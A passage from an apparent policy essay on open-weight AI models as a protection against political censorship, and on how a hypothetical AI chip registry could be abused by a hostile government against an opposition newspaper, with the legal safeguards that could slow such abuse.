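Censorship trained into a model's weights stays there, as DeepSeek's R1 shows, but other people can try to remove it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to answer questions censored in China. Ball and Hackemann note that changes made after pre-training are fairly shallow and that further training can undo them. But if facts were missing from the original training data, somebody has to add them.

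Governments can make open-weight models harder to use. Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in 2023. Hardware is another obstacle. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, so at one byte each it needs at least 671 gigabytes of memory, or nine 80-gigabyte H100 chips. A chip registry or a rule that chips run only approved software could therefore keep people from running the larger models. Smaller ones run on a laptop, but they store less knowledge and make more mistakes.

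Open weights also create a safety risk, because a model that helps a dissident read banned history might, with its safeguards removed, help a criminal attack a hospital's computers. But someone who wants to know what happened in Beijing in 1989 doesn't need a model that can find unknown software flaws. Developers could release models of modest ability and filter dangerous biology, but not history, out of the training data. Filtering is imperfect, and small models keep improving, so a level of ability that is safe this year may not be safe for long. Still, a government that banned all open weights would remove one of the few protections against political control that work even when courts fail.

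### A chip registry under a hostile government

In a hypothetical country, anyone with more than 1,000 advanced AI chips must report to a registry how many they have and where. The law allows two uses of the registry: catching smugglers and checking declarations about large training runs. A safety agency writes the technical rules. A separate office holds the records, and parliament appoints its head for a fixed term.

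The office may share a record only if a judge approves a request that names one owner and one listed offence. Any new purpose needs a vote in parliament and a court's approval. The law and every order under it expire after five years. The office must publish each removal from the registry and the reasons for it, and owners can keep using their chips while they appeal.

The registry doesn't record the names of cloud companies' customers. Lu concluded that the US Constitution probably wouldn't protect those customers' identities. Leaving the names out protects customers more than any rule on sharing them would, though officials could still ask the cloud company for them.

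Now suppose a new government wants to silence an opposition newspaper. The newspaper owns no AI chips, but it rents servers from a cloud company that owns 5,000. The government could try any of these steps against the company:

| Step | Who could stop it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ask privately for the company's record | The head of the registry office | Probably nobody, unless staff talk |
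| Replace the head of the office early | Parliament or a court | The press and the public |
| Copy the whole registry to the interior ministry | The head of the office, or a judge if someone sues | Officials, until the arrangement leaks |
| Add "public order" to the permitted uses | Parliament or the reviewing court | Anyone who follows parliament |
| Lower the threshold to 10 chips, to cover smaller hosts | The safety agency or a court | Specialists who read technical rules |
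| Remove the company and order its chips shut down | A judge on appeal | The company at once, then the public |
| Renew the law after five years | Parliament | The press and the public |

If the courts are independent, changing the permitted uses would take months, and the newspaper could report on the attempt and move its website abroad. Copying the records would be faster and quieter. As with the IRS, a judge might rule against the copying only after the ministry had the records.

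The government may not need any of these steps. It could repeatedly send inspectors to look for smuggled chips at the company, which is a permitted use. Each visit would disrupt the business, and an official could privately tell the company that the trouble might end if the newspaper found another host.

The law could make it harder to single out a company by requiring the office to choose inspections by lottery and publish the results. Suppose 40 owners are registered and the office draws 10 inspections a year, with every owner equally likely each time. The chance that a particular owner gets four or more is about one in 14,000, so a company inspected four times in a year would have good evidence to show a judge. Inspectors also need to follow up genuine tips, so the law could allow extra visits with a judge's approval.

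A government that controls parliament and the courts could take every step in the table within days. Russia's parliament needed only three days to let prosecutors block websites without a judge's approval. The head of the registry office could still refuse, resign or warn the company, at some personal risk. The newspaper would be safer if it already had a copy of its website on servers in another country.
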